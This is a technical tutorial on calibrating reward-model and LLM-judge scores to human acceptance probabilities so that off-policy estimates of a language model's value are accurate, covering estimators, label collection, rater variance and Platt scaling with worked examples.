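# Calibrating reward-model and judge scores to human outcome probabilities for off-policy value estimation

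## Why an average score is not a policy's value

Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by one decision rule to estimate how well a different rule would perform. Its older applications are in advertising, news recommendation and medicine, where trying a new rule on real people can be expensive or dangerous. Developers of language models face a similar task when they have human judgements of one model's responses and want to know how people would judge another's. Collecting new judgements for every model is slow and costly, so developers often have an automatic grader score the new model's responses and then average the scores. They can learn how people would judge the responses from that average only if they know how the scores relate to human judgements. Calibration establishes that relation using a small set of human labels.

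A policy, written $\pi$, is a language model with its instructions and settings, seen as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to each prompt $x$. The logging policy $\pi_0$ is the policy whose responses somebody recorded and, usually, had people label. The target policy $\pi$ is the one whose performance is in question. The human outcome $Y$ is what a person reports about a response on a scale from 0 to 1; in the simplest case it is 1 for "accepted" and 0 for "rejected". The value of a policy is the average human outcome that it would get over a stated set of prompts $D$:

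$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,Y\,]$$

With an accept-or-reject outcome, a value of 0.7 means that people would accept 70 per cent of the policy's responses to those prompts. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses a different outcome. The policy produces a ranked list of responses, and its value is the probability that a person's favourite from the list is the response the policy ranked first.

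### Three estimators

In the classical setting, the only data available are logs. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a website that picks an advertisement for each visitor. The log records only whether the visitor clicked on the advertisement shown. If a new rule would have picked a different one, the log has no outcome for that choice. Statisticians have three families of estimator for handling these missing outcomes.

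Importance weighting reuses the recorded outcomes and changes how much each one counts:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,Y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

A response that the target policy would give twice as often as the logging policy counts twice. The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are correct and the logging policy could have produced every response the target policy can produce. However, its variance can be high when the two policies differ a lot, because a few responses with very large weights can dominate the sum.

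The direct method replaces outcomes with predictions. Let $S$ be the score that a grader gives to a response, and let $f$ be a calibration map, a function that turns a score into an expected human outcome. For $N$ responses of the target policy,

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(S_j)$$

The method predicts the outcome of each response that the target policy gives and averages the predictions. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) notes that it is also called regression adjustment and imputation. In its classical form, the predictor uses the situation and the action directly, without an intermediate score. The estimate usually has low variance because the method uses no weights, but it can be biased. Dudík and colleagues point out that people typically fit the predictor without knowing the target policy, so it may be accurate on responses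 that this policy rarely gives and inaccurate on those it gives often.

The doubly robust estimator combines the two:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\bigl(Y_i - f(S_i)\bigr)$$

The doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and corrects them by the weighted prediction errors on the labelled responses. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied this existing idea to evaluating policies from logs. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the predictor or the probabilities in the weights are accurate. Dudík and colleagues show that when both are somewhat wrong, the bias is the average, over the target policy's choices, of the prediction error multiplied by the relative error in the logging probabilities, so the bias is much smaller than either error when both are small.

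### Cheap responses, scarce labels

Language models seldom fit the classical setting for off-policy evaluation, where an advertiser, for example, cannot find out how yesterday's visitor would have reacted to a different advertisement. Anyone with access to a model can run it on yesterday's prompts and read its responses, but human verdicts are scarce. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) represents this situation as two datasets: a small labelled sample of the logging policy's responses, and a larger unlabelled set of the target policy's responses to prompts of the same kind. A grader can score the responses in both datasets.

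Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, distinguish evaluation from logs alone, evaluation from fresh responses, and hybrids that use both. They observe that in all three, the map from score to outcome comes from the logging policy's labelled responses. In evaluation from fresh responses, the target policy generates the text being scored, so only the map comes from another policy.

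Importance weights are also hard to obtain for long texts. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a model generates one at a time), so small differences multiply. If the target policy gives each of 300 tokens a probability 2 per cent lower than the logging policy does, the weight on the whole response is $0.98^{300}$, or about 0.002. Many commercial interfaces do not provide the probabilities. The direct method does not need importance weights, but it depends entirely on $f$.

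In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) explicitly separate producing responses from judging them, and they give a reason to distrust ratings taken straight from usage logs. Users choose their own models, and a reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate its summaries more generously. Comparing average logged ratings therefore mixes the quality of the models with the tastes of the people who chose them. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that each model's value can be recovered by replaying the model on stored prompts to get responses and running a small experiment that randomly assigns models to users to get outcomes. The value is the average, over the replayed responses, of the outcome expected for each prompt and response based on the experiment. The proof assumes that the choice of model affects the outcome only through the text, and that the user's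 hidden traits don't influence the text once the prompt is fixed. The second assumption generally fails in conversations of several rounds, and the theorem is restricted to single exchanges.

### Reward-model scores and judge ratings

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human preferences to give each response a score. The standard kind builds on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Its training data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one a person preferred. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, the probability that one response beats the other depends on the difference between their scores $r$:

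$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which makes the recorded choices as probable as the network allows.

The formula assumes that each response to a prompt has a fixed utility, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the response with the higher total. It also assumes that the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out these assumptions in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. If the difference were normally distributed instead, the curve linking score differences to preferences would have a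 slightly different shape.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the training loss. The data therefore can't determine this prompt offset. A single Bradley-Terry score has no meaning as a probability by itself, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration layer wherever an application needs a probability. The offset doesn't matter for choosing the best of several responses to the same prompt because, as Sun and colleagues argue, any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same winner. But an average over prompts depends on the offsets, and Bhargava and colleagues call a value computed from such latent rewards "not interpretable".

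Some reward models learn instead from single responses that people have marked good or bad. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this training aims for a score equal to the log-odds that the response is good, so the sigmoid of such a score is the probability that the response is good. With a Bradley-Terry score, one must first subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt, and the sigmoid of the difference is the probability that the response beats the reference.

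An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that grades a response to a prompt according to instructions, often on a scale from 1 to 5. The grades are ordered labels, so a 4 need not correspond to any particular rate of human acceptance, and the step from 1 to 2 need not be worth as much to people as the step from 4 to 5. Two judges can rank every response in the same order and still use different parts of the scale.

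Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, illustrate this with a worker who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale where 7 means usable without edits. A judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both put the summaries in the same order, but the worker rates three as usable and the judge rates none as usable. Their audit suggests that the problem is common. They compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 ratings by people who reported experience in the relevant occupation. All 33 ordered responses better than chance, but the share of responses they rated acceptable ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 per cent, against 61.1 per cent for the workers. Only one worker rated each response, so the human ratings are noisy, but that noise cannot plausibly explain such a wide range.

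### How averaging can reverse an order

Average scores can rank two policies wrongly even when the sigmoid of each score is exactly the probability that a person accepts the response. For example, suppose policy A always scores 1, while policy B scores 4 half the time and −1 half the time. B has the higher average score, 1.5 compared with 1, but people accept about 63% of its responses, compared with 73% of A's.

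| Policy | Scores | Mean score | Acceptance probabilities | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 1 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| B | 4 or −1, equally often | 1.5 | 0.982 or 0.269 | 0.625 |

A has the higher value, although B has the higher mean score. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so how much a one-point change in score affects the probability depends on the starting score. A three-point increase from 1 to 4 raises the probability by only 0.251, while a two-point decrease from 1 to −1 lowers it by 0.462.

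Converting the average score to a probability does not fix the problem, because the sigmoid of B's mean score is 0.818, far above its real value of 0.625. Stretching or shifting the scores before averaging does not help either, because the means stay in the same order. Each response's score has to be converted to a probability before averaging.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows how much the flat end of the curve can affect an average score. Suppose one response beats a good reference 99 per cent of the time and another beats it 99.9 per cent of the time. Their Bradley-Terry scores differ by about 2.3, the same gap as between responses that beat the reference 50 and 91 per cent of the time. A reader would hardly notice the difference between the first two responses, but an average of raw scores counts both gaps equally.

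### Calibration, ranking and being right on average

A map $f$ is calibrated on a set of responses if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y \mid f(S)\,] = f(S)$$

In words, people accept 70 per cent of the responses for which the map predicts 0.7, and the same holds for every other prediction. Two other properties are easy to confuse with this one. A map ranks correctly if it gives higher predictions to responses that people accept more often. It is right on average if its mean prediction equals the mean outcome.

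A small example shows that one of the properties can hold without another. Suppose the responses fall into two groups of equal size, and people accept 40 per cent of the first and 80 per cent of the second. The mean outcome is then 0.6.

| Predictions for groups one and two | Ranks correctly | Right on average | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | yes | no | no |
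| 0.2 and 1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | no | yes | no |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | no | yes | yes |

The constant prediction in the last row, equal to the overall acceptance rate, is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling responses apart. Calibration guarantees a correct average on the same set of responses, since averaging both sides of the definition gives $\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[f(S)]$. The table shows that a correct average does not guarantee calibration.

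A judge can rank responses correctly and still give scores at the wrong level. Lyu and Thompson prove this by multiplying a judge's scores by a positive number and adding a constant, separately for each task. This preserves every ordering within a task, but the constants can be chosen to give the tasks any mean scores. Even a judge with an accurate mean rating can misestimate the acceptance rate. In their audit, GPT-OSS-120B, scoring responses one at a time, rated only 0.12 points above the workers on average, but it overestimated the share of acceptable responses by 17.3 percentage points because its ratings bunched near the threshold.

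All three properties depend on both the map and the set of responses it is applied to. A different policy produces a different set, so a map that is calibrated on the logging policy's responses may not be calibrated on the target policy's.

### The error of the direct method

How far a wrong map throws off an estimated value follows from one line of algebra. Call the human outcome minus the predicted outcome the residual, $\varepsilon = Y - f(S)$. For any response, $Y = f(S) + \varepsilon$. Averaging both sides over the target policy's responses gives

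$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(S)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varepsilon]$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(S)]$ is what the direct method estimates, and with enough responses its sampling noise becomes negligible. Therefore

$$V(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(S)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,Y - f(S)\,]$$

The error of the direct method equals the mean residual under the target policy. Dudík and colleagues give the same result for the classical setting, and Landesberg and Narayan build their method for language models on it. Landesberg and Narayan's experiments use GPT-5's verdicts in place of human ones, but the identity is arithmetic and holds for any source of $Y$. It also needs no assumption about the map. A map that is crude, or miscalibrated in every subgroup, still gives the right value if its errors cancel over the target policy's responses. This condition, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varepsilon] = 0$, is called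 mean transport. It is weaker than calibration and does not show how good the predictions are for any particular kind of response.

The correction term of the doubly robust estimator estimates $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varepsilon]$, the term in the identity that the average score omits, because the weighted residuals $w_i\,(Y_i - f(S_i))$ have this expectation over the logging policy's responses. Setting every weight to 1 gives the prediction-powered estimator, which adds the unweighted average of the residuals in the labelled sample. That average estimates the mean residual under the logging policy. As Xiang and colleagues note, the result is unbiased for a different target policy only if the prediction error has the same mean under both policies.

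Ranking two policies asks less of the map than reporting a level. For policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

$$V(\pi_1) - V(\pi_2) = \bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[f(S)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}[f(S)]\bigr) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[\varepsilon] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}[\varepsilon]\bigr)$$

An error common to two policies cancels when they are compared. If the calibration map overestimates both by 0.10, policies with true values of 0.70 and 0.65 are estimated at 0.80 and 0.75. The order is right, but a developer who requires a value of at least 0.75 before release would wrongly pass them both. If the map overestimates only the weaker policy by 0.10, the estimates are 0.70 and 0.75, and the order is wrong too. Ranking the policies correctly therefore requires their mean residuals to differ by less than the gap between the estimates, while estimating a policy's value accurately requires a mean residual close to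 zero.

Policies A and B show how a map that looks sound can fail on both counts. Suppose that all the human labels come from B, whose responses score only 4 or −1, and that an analyst draws a straight line through the acceptance rates at those two scores. This map is perfectly calibrated on B's responses, with a mean residual of zero. At a score of 1, which B never receives, the line predicts 0.554, but people accept A's responses with probability 0.731. A's mean residual is therefore 0.177, and the direct method estimates A's value at 0.554, below B's 0.625. The prediction-powered correction doesn't change this estimate because it adds B's mean residual, which is zero. The analyst could detect the mistake only with outcomes for A's own responses or independent evidence about the shape of the curve between −1 and 4.

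## Choosing the human outcome and collecting labels

A calibration map predicts whatever the labels record. Developers have to decide what to ask people before collecting labels, because different questions about the same responses can produce different values and even a different ranking of policies.

### What to ask people

The simplest outcome is whether a response is acceptable. Developers can compare the resulting value directly with a requirement such as "at least 75 per cent", but this outcome doesn't distinguish an excellent response from a barely adequate one.

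A rating from 1 to 5 keeps that distinction. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 puts the rating on a scale from 0 to 1, but averaging the results treats every step as equally valuable. Suppose people rate every response from one policy 3, and rate half of another policy's responses 5 and the other half 1. Both policies have a mean of 0.5. If people can only use responses rated 4 or higher, none of the first policy's responses are usable, while half of the second's are. A developer who cares about usability should code ratings of 4 and 5 as 1 and lower ratings as 0.

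When several people rate each response, a threshold can apply to each person's rating or to the share of raters who agree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) analyses the second kind of rule, which counts an item as toxic if at least a chosen share of raters would call it toxic. The two kinds of rule can give a policy very different values. If 60 per cent of people accept each of a policy's responses, its value is 0.6 when every verdict counts separately and 1 when the majority decides.

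People can also compare a policy's response with a baseline policy's response to the same prompt. The policy's value is then its win rate, which depends on the baseline as much as on the policy.

The last option is to record what users do later, such as whether they keep a draft or come back the next week. Landesberg and Narayan's method allows for such outcomes. These may be closest to what a company cares about, but they arrive slowly and depend on more than the text of one response. Users' direct evaluations can also depend on more than the response. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) assigned participants to different framings of the models they used and found that their evaluations reflected expectations more than performance. For a separate check, the researchers hid the model, the framing and the judge's score from three independent raters. People who label a calibration sample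 shouldn't see this information either.

| Outcome | Coding | What the value means |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 1 if accepted, 0 if rejected | Share of responses that people accept |
| Mean rating | (rating − 1) / 4 | Average rating, if all steps are worth the same |
| Rating threshold | 1 for a 4 or 5, otherwise 0 | Share of responses that meet a stated standard |
| Win against a baseline | 1 for a win, ½ for a tie, 0 for a loss | How often people prefer the policy to that baseline |
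| Later behaviour | for example, 1 if the user keeps the draft | How often that behaviour follows a response |

### Win probabilities from a reward model

A Bradley-Terry reward model offers a shortcut to a win rate, because its training formula already turns a difference between two scores into a probability. With $y$ drawn from the target policy and $y_0$ from the baseline policy, the predicted win rate is

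$$W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\,\sigma\bigl(r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\bigr)\,\bigr]$$

For each prompt, the analyst generates one response from each policy and scores both. Subtracting the baseline's score from the target's cancels the prompt offset, and applying the sigmoid to the difference gives the predicted probability that the target's response wins. The average of these probabilities over prompts is the predicted win rate. If the target policy leads by 3 on half the prompts and trails by 1 on the other half, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, and the predicted win rate is 0.61.

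The result is a prediction of the human win rate, since nobody has compared the responses. It is right only if the reward model's probabilities are right on average for these prompts and these two policies. A reward model can always score the better response higher and still exaggerate the difference. If it scores the target policy's response 3 points higher on every prompt, the predicted win rate is 95 per cent, even if people prefer that policy's responses only 80 per cent of the time.

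Standard benchmarks for reward models do not settle this, because they usually measure how often the preferred response gets the higher score. That accuracy also depends heavily on the test. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at 93.8 per cent on Reward Bench, which has known contamination problems, and 56.6 per cent on PPE-P, a set of preference comparisons. An analyst who wants to use $W(\pi)$ should have people compare a random sample of the actual pairs and check the predictions against their choices.

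Even with a correct win rate, we still would not know whether either response is acceptable. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* raises this problem with Bradley-Terry scores, which have no trusted threshold for acceptance. It instead trains a reward model partly on labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", so that regions of the score scale correspond to levels of quality.

### Sood's pairwise win rate

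Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, proposes estimating a win rate instead of a level when a judge is better at ordering responses than at measuring them. Policies A and B answer the same prompt. Let $Y_{A,B}$ be 1 if A's response is better, 0 if B's is better and ½ if they are equally good. The quantity to estimate is its average over prompts:

$$\theta_{A,B} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y_{A,B}\,]$$

The judge can compare the two responses directly, or it can score them separately and the analyst can take the difference $z$. A set of labelled pairs then provides the map from $z$ to a probability. One of the maps that Sood suggests is a symmetric logistic curve,

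$$m(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta z}}$$

where the analyst fits the slope $\beta$ to the labels. A tie gives a probability of 0.5. Swapping the responses changes $m$ to $1-m$, so the estimated win rates of A over B and B over A add up to 1. The final estimate is the average of $m(z)$ over prompts that need no labels.

Sood tried the idea on a public sample from Landesberg and Narayan's project, with 1,000 responses from the logging policy. The small model GPT-4.1-nano scored the responses and GPT-5 labelled 480 of them, so the analysis contains no human judgements. The scores and labels correlated at only 0.39. GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85 to 61 per cent of the labelled responses and at least 0.85 to 86 per cent, whereas GPT-5 gave at least 0.85 to 48 per cent. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found that judges bunch their ratings of single responses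 and often produce ties. When a judge rated the same response ten times, at least one in five ratings differed from its most frequent one.

Sood then formed 111,400 pairs from the 480 responses, leaving out pairs with equal labels. When the judge's two scores differed, the response with the higher score also had the higher label 73.6 per cent of the time. Sood concludes that the judge is more useful for comparing responses than for measuring them.

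This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 73.6 per cent excludes ties, and counting each tie as half a success lowers it to 64.1 per cent. If two normally distributed quantities have a correlation of 0.39, they order about 63 per cent of random pairs the same way, so the correlation and the pairwise result show roughly the same agreement. The fitted curve had a mean squared error of 0.223, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 0.5. These pairs also mix responses to different prompts, while the win rate compares responses to the same prompt.

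The sample includes 49 labelled pairs that share a prompt. The judge gave tied scores to 23 of them and picked the better response in 22 of the other 26. However, 18 of those 22 pairs involved a policy designed to be unhelpful. When the logging policy was compared with a copy of itself or a policy with a modified prompt, the judge was right in only 4 of 8 untied pairs. Eight pairs are too few to prove that the judge was guessing, but they provide no evidence that it can distinguish policies of similar quality.

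A win rate also doesn't measure how much better or worse each response is. Suppose people accept B's responses with probability 0.75 on every prompt, and A's with probability 0.80 on six prompts out of ten and 0.20 on the other four. If the response people are more likely to accept wins, A wins 60 per cent of the time, but its overall acceptance rate is only 0.56, compared with 0.75 for B. Nor can a win rate show whether a policy is safe, since two policies that give equally dangerous advice can have a win rate of 0.5 against each other, and so can two harmless ones. Sood accepts that safety thresholds and cost-benefit calculations need more than a win rate.

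### Drawing the labelled sample

Landesberg and Narayan label responses from the logging policy, fit one map, apply it to several target policies, and check it on each with a small additional sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends labelling responses from every policy under comparison. If the policies answer the same prompts, people should label the same prompts for each. This design needs more labels as the number of policies grows, but the correction for each policy comes from its own responses and doesn't depend on mean transport. For a comparison of only two policies, the extra labels will often be worth collecting.

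Whichever policies supply the responses, the simplest sound rule is to choose at random which ones people label. Ratings that users volunteer are a poor substitute because delighted and annoyed users may be more likely to leave them. A developer can safely collect extra labels for rare or difficult cases if every response has a known, non-zero chance of selection and the analyst divides each label's weight by that chance, as Landesberg and Narayan do in the general form of their estimator.

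Suppose people accept 80 per cent of 900 easy responses and 30 per cent of 100 hard ones, for an overall acceptance rate of 75 per cent. If people label 50 of each kind, the plain average of the labels would be about 55 per cent. Each easy label stands for 18 responses and each hard label for 2, so weighting the labels by those numbers brings the average back to about 75 per cent.

Analysts usually split the labelled sample into folds, fit the map on all but one, and compute residuals on the one left out. All responses to one prompt should go into the same fold. Otherwise the map could learn from one response that people dislike any answer to that prompt, and then appear accurate on the other responses to it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an experiment with five LLM judges, followed this rule by keeping each article or conversation on one side of its split. The experimenters also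 left the human labels for the evaluation part untouched until they had fixed the list of items.

Revising the judge requires separate data. Arawjo warns that even reading a few disagreements and rewording the judge's prompt makes the judge look more accurate on those items than it is on others.

### How many labels

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per policy and sets an absolute minimum of 15. How much the judge's scores add to those labels depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the scores and the human labels. With $N_{\text{lab}}$ labels among $N$ scored responses, the estimate is about as precise as one from this many human labels alone:

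$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\,(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

With 50 labels, 1,000 scored responses and $\rho^2 = 0.4$, the effective number of labels is 81. Arawjo advises against using a judge with $\rho^2$ below 0.2. The judge in Sood's sample would fall below that threshold even with GPT-5's labels as the standard, since $\rho$ is 0.39 and $\rho^2$ is 0.15. The effective number of labels would then be only about 58.

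Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider judges that simply pass or fail each response. They use human labels to estimate two rates: $q_1$, the share of acceptable responses that the judge passes, and $q_0$, the share of unacceptable ones that it fails. If the judge passes a share $p$ of the policy's responses, the corrected value is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

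In their example, $q_1$ is 0.9, $q_0$ is 0.7 and $p$ is 0.3, and they report that about 200 labels give a 95 per cent interval shorter than 0.1. This number is not a general rule, because the example's corrected value is zero and the method cuts the interval off there. The corrected value is zero because the judge passes 30 per cent of bad responses, so it would have the same pass rate if every response were bad. If the judge passed half the responses, the corrected value would be one third. Their variance formula then gives nearly 900 labels for an interval of the same length, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected responses.

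Lee and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by collecting a pilot sample of, say, ten accepted and ten rejected responses, then gathering more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. This works for $q_1$ and $q_0$ because each rate is estimated from only one kind of response. It would distort an ordinary calibration map, which needs the acceptance rate at each score, because choosing responses by their human verdicts changes those rates. Responses for such a map can be chosen by score instead, which leaves the rates unchanged.

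A calibration map also needs labels across the range of scores. With a judge like Sood's, about 61 of 100 randomly sampled labels would fall at a single score, leaving about 39 to fit the rest of the map.

### Raters and rubrics

People agree much more on some tasks than on others. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had seven raters, some human and some LLMs, classify 90 items by criteria such as whether research had "substantially resolved" a question. Cohen's kappa between the human raters was only about 0.2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes part of the disagreement to a rubric that left "substantially resolved" too vague, and advises against quoting any rate without naming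 the rater.

Disagreement does not always call for several raters per response. Suppose $n$ responses each get $k$ verdicts from different people. The variance of the average verdict is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much responses differ in their acceptance rates and $\sigma_w^2$ how much people differ over the same response. With a fixed budget of $nk$ verdicts, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as $n$ grows. If both variances are 0.105, then 600 responses with one verdict each give a standard error of 0.019, while 200 responses with three verdicts each give 0.026. One verdict per response is therefore the most efficient way to estimate an average acceptance rate.

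A majority outcome needs more than one rating per item, because one person's verdict does not reliably match the majority's. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one rating per item differed from the whole population's decision on 30 per cent of items. Whichever outcome is chosen, it is useful to have several people rate a few of the items, because this shows how much people disagree.

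The formula assumes that a different person judges each response, but in practice the same people label many. If acceptance rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.10 and four people do all the labelling, differences in leniency contribute a standard error of 0.05 to the estimate, however many responses they label.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much keeping track of raters affects significance tests in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They simulated comparisons between two models using 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. With 5,000 ratings, a test that ignored who gave each rating produced a p-value of 0.019 for a difference in accuracy. Accounting for the raters raised it to 0.045. In a set of social media comments, where the same people rated batches of 20, accounting for the batches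 raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item than the usual three to five, but in their results the number needed depends on the measure. When they used the fewest total ratings that were sufficient for the comments, accuracy needed only one rating per item, while a measure of the full spread of opinions needed 20. A labelling project should spread the work over many people and record an anonymous identifier with each verdict.

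The raters and the rubric's wording are part of the outcome's definition. Licensed radiologists and patients may accept different summaries of a scan, and neither group's acceptance rate is a noisy estimate of the other's. The answer options also matter because, as Guerdan and colleagues note, some raters find both "yes" and "no" reasonable, and a form with only those options makes them pick one. Adding "maybe" and instructing raters to use it when both answers seem reasonable preserves this information. In their simulations, judges chosen using one rating per item on such a form performed as well as judges chosen using three ratings per item on the yes/no form.

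A rubric clarified by a language model still needs to be tested with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying a rubric without human labels made LLM judges agree more with each other, but not with humans. If a developer changes the rubric substantially, the old labels measure a different outcome, so the calibration map needs new labels.

### When a stronger model supplies the labels

Labels from a stronger model make large experiments affordable, but the value then measures that model's approval. Let $Y^H$ be the human outcome for a response and $Y^M$ the stronger model's label. The human value of a policy is

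$$V^H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[f(S)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,Y^M - f(S)\,] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,Y^H - Y^M\,]$$

A check sample labelled by the stronger model can estimate the second term but not the third. Suppose the model accepts 80 per cent of a policy's responses and people accept 75 per cent. A map can predict the model's labels perfectly and still overestimate the human value by 0.05. Collecting more of the model's labels narrows the interval but doesn't reduce this error.

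A judge can agree closely with people and still make such an error. Arawjo demonstrates this with synthetic data for two versions of a tool that gives written feedback on practice job interviews. The more concise version is better by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, but the simulated judge gives longer feedback higher scores and rates the concise version 0.08 points lower than the other. The judge's agreement with human scores was 0.83, where 1 is perfect, in a check on 15 items per version.

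Agreement between models is no safer as evidence, because the models may share biases. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* reports a kappa of 0.60 between two frontier models from different companies, about three times the kappa between people. The judge and the labelling model in Sood's sample both come from OpenAI, so some of their agreement may reflect common training.

A developer can still benefit from the stronger model by treating its verdicts as scores and calibrating them with human labels. If those verdicts correlate more strongly with human outcomes than a cheap judge's scores do, the same number of human labels gives a larger effective sample under Arawjo's formula.

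## Fitting the map from score to outcome

After people label a sample of scored responses, the analyst fits a curve that maps scores to outcome probabilities. The usual methods differ mainly in which curve shapes they allow. In the example below, a judge rated 200 responses from the logging policy on a scale of 1 to 5, and people accepted or rejected each one.

| Judge's rating | Responses | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
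|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 50 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 60 | 36 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 |
| All | 200 | 92 | 0.46 |

Rescaling the ratings to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would give an average of 0.5875, almost 13 percentage points above the true acceptance rate. The ratings still have a correlation of 0.44 with acceptance. The acceptance rate rises with the rating except for a dip of 0.04 between 2 and 3, which could easily be chance because the standard error of that difference is about 0.10.

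### Platt scaling

John Platt proposed this method in 1999 to get probabilities from support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. It is a logistic regression with the score as its only predictor:

$$f(S) = \sigma(aS + b)$$

The analyst chooses the slope $a$ and the intercept $b$ that make the recorded verdicts most probable. At the best fit, two equations hold:

$$\sum_i \bigl(Y_i - f(S_i)\bigr) = 0, \qquad \sum_i S_i\,\bigl(Y_i - f(S_i)\bigr) = 0$$

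The left equation comes from the intercept and makes the predicted number of acceptances equal the actual number, so the map preserves the mean of the labelled sample. The right equation comes from the slope and removes any linear trend in the residuals.

For the 200 responses, $a$ is 0.872 and $b$ is −3.154. Each extra rating point multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 2.4. The predicted probabilities of acceptance for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.093, 0.196, 0.369, 0.583 and 0.770, and the average prediction over the 200 responses is 0.46.

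Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve, so it can't reproduce the dip. At a rating of 3, it predicts an acceptance rate of 36.9 per cent, but the observed rate was only 26 per cent. A chi-squared test of the fit gives a p-value of about 0.18, so 200 labels are not enough to rule out the S shape.

The method works well with few labels because it uses all of them to estimate just two parameters. It fails if every accepted response scores higher than every rejected one, because a steeper curve then always fits better and the slope grows without limit. Platt's original version avoids this by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with $(n_+ + 1)/(n_+ + 2)$ and $1/(n_- + 2)$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of accepted and rejected responses. This changes the mean prediction slightly when labels are scarce. With 2 acceptances among 20 responses, the predictions average 0.12 instead of 0.10. Penalizing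 large slopes also prevents the failure, and it doesn't change the mean if the intercept isn't penalized.

Tied scores are not a problem because they get the same prediction. Outside the range of labelled scores, the curve continues towards 0 or 1, so a reward-model score far above that range gets a prediction close to 1 even though nobody has judged a response with such a score.

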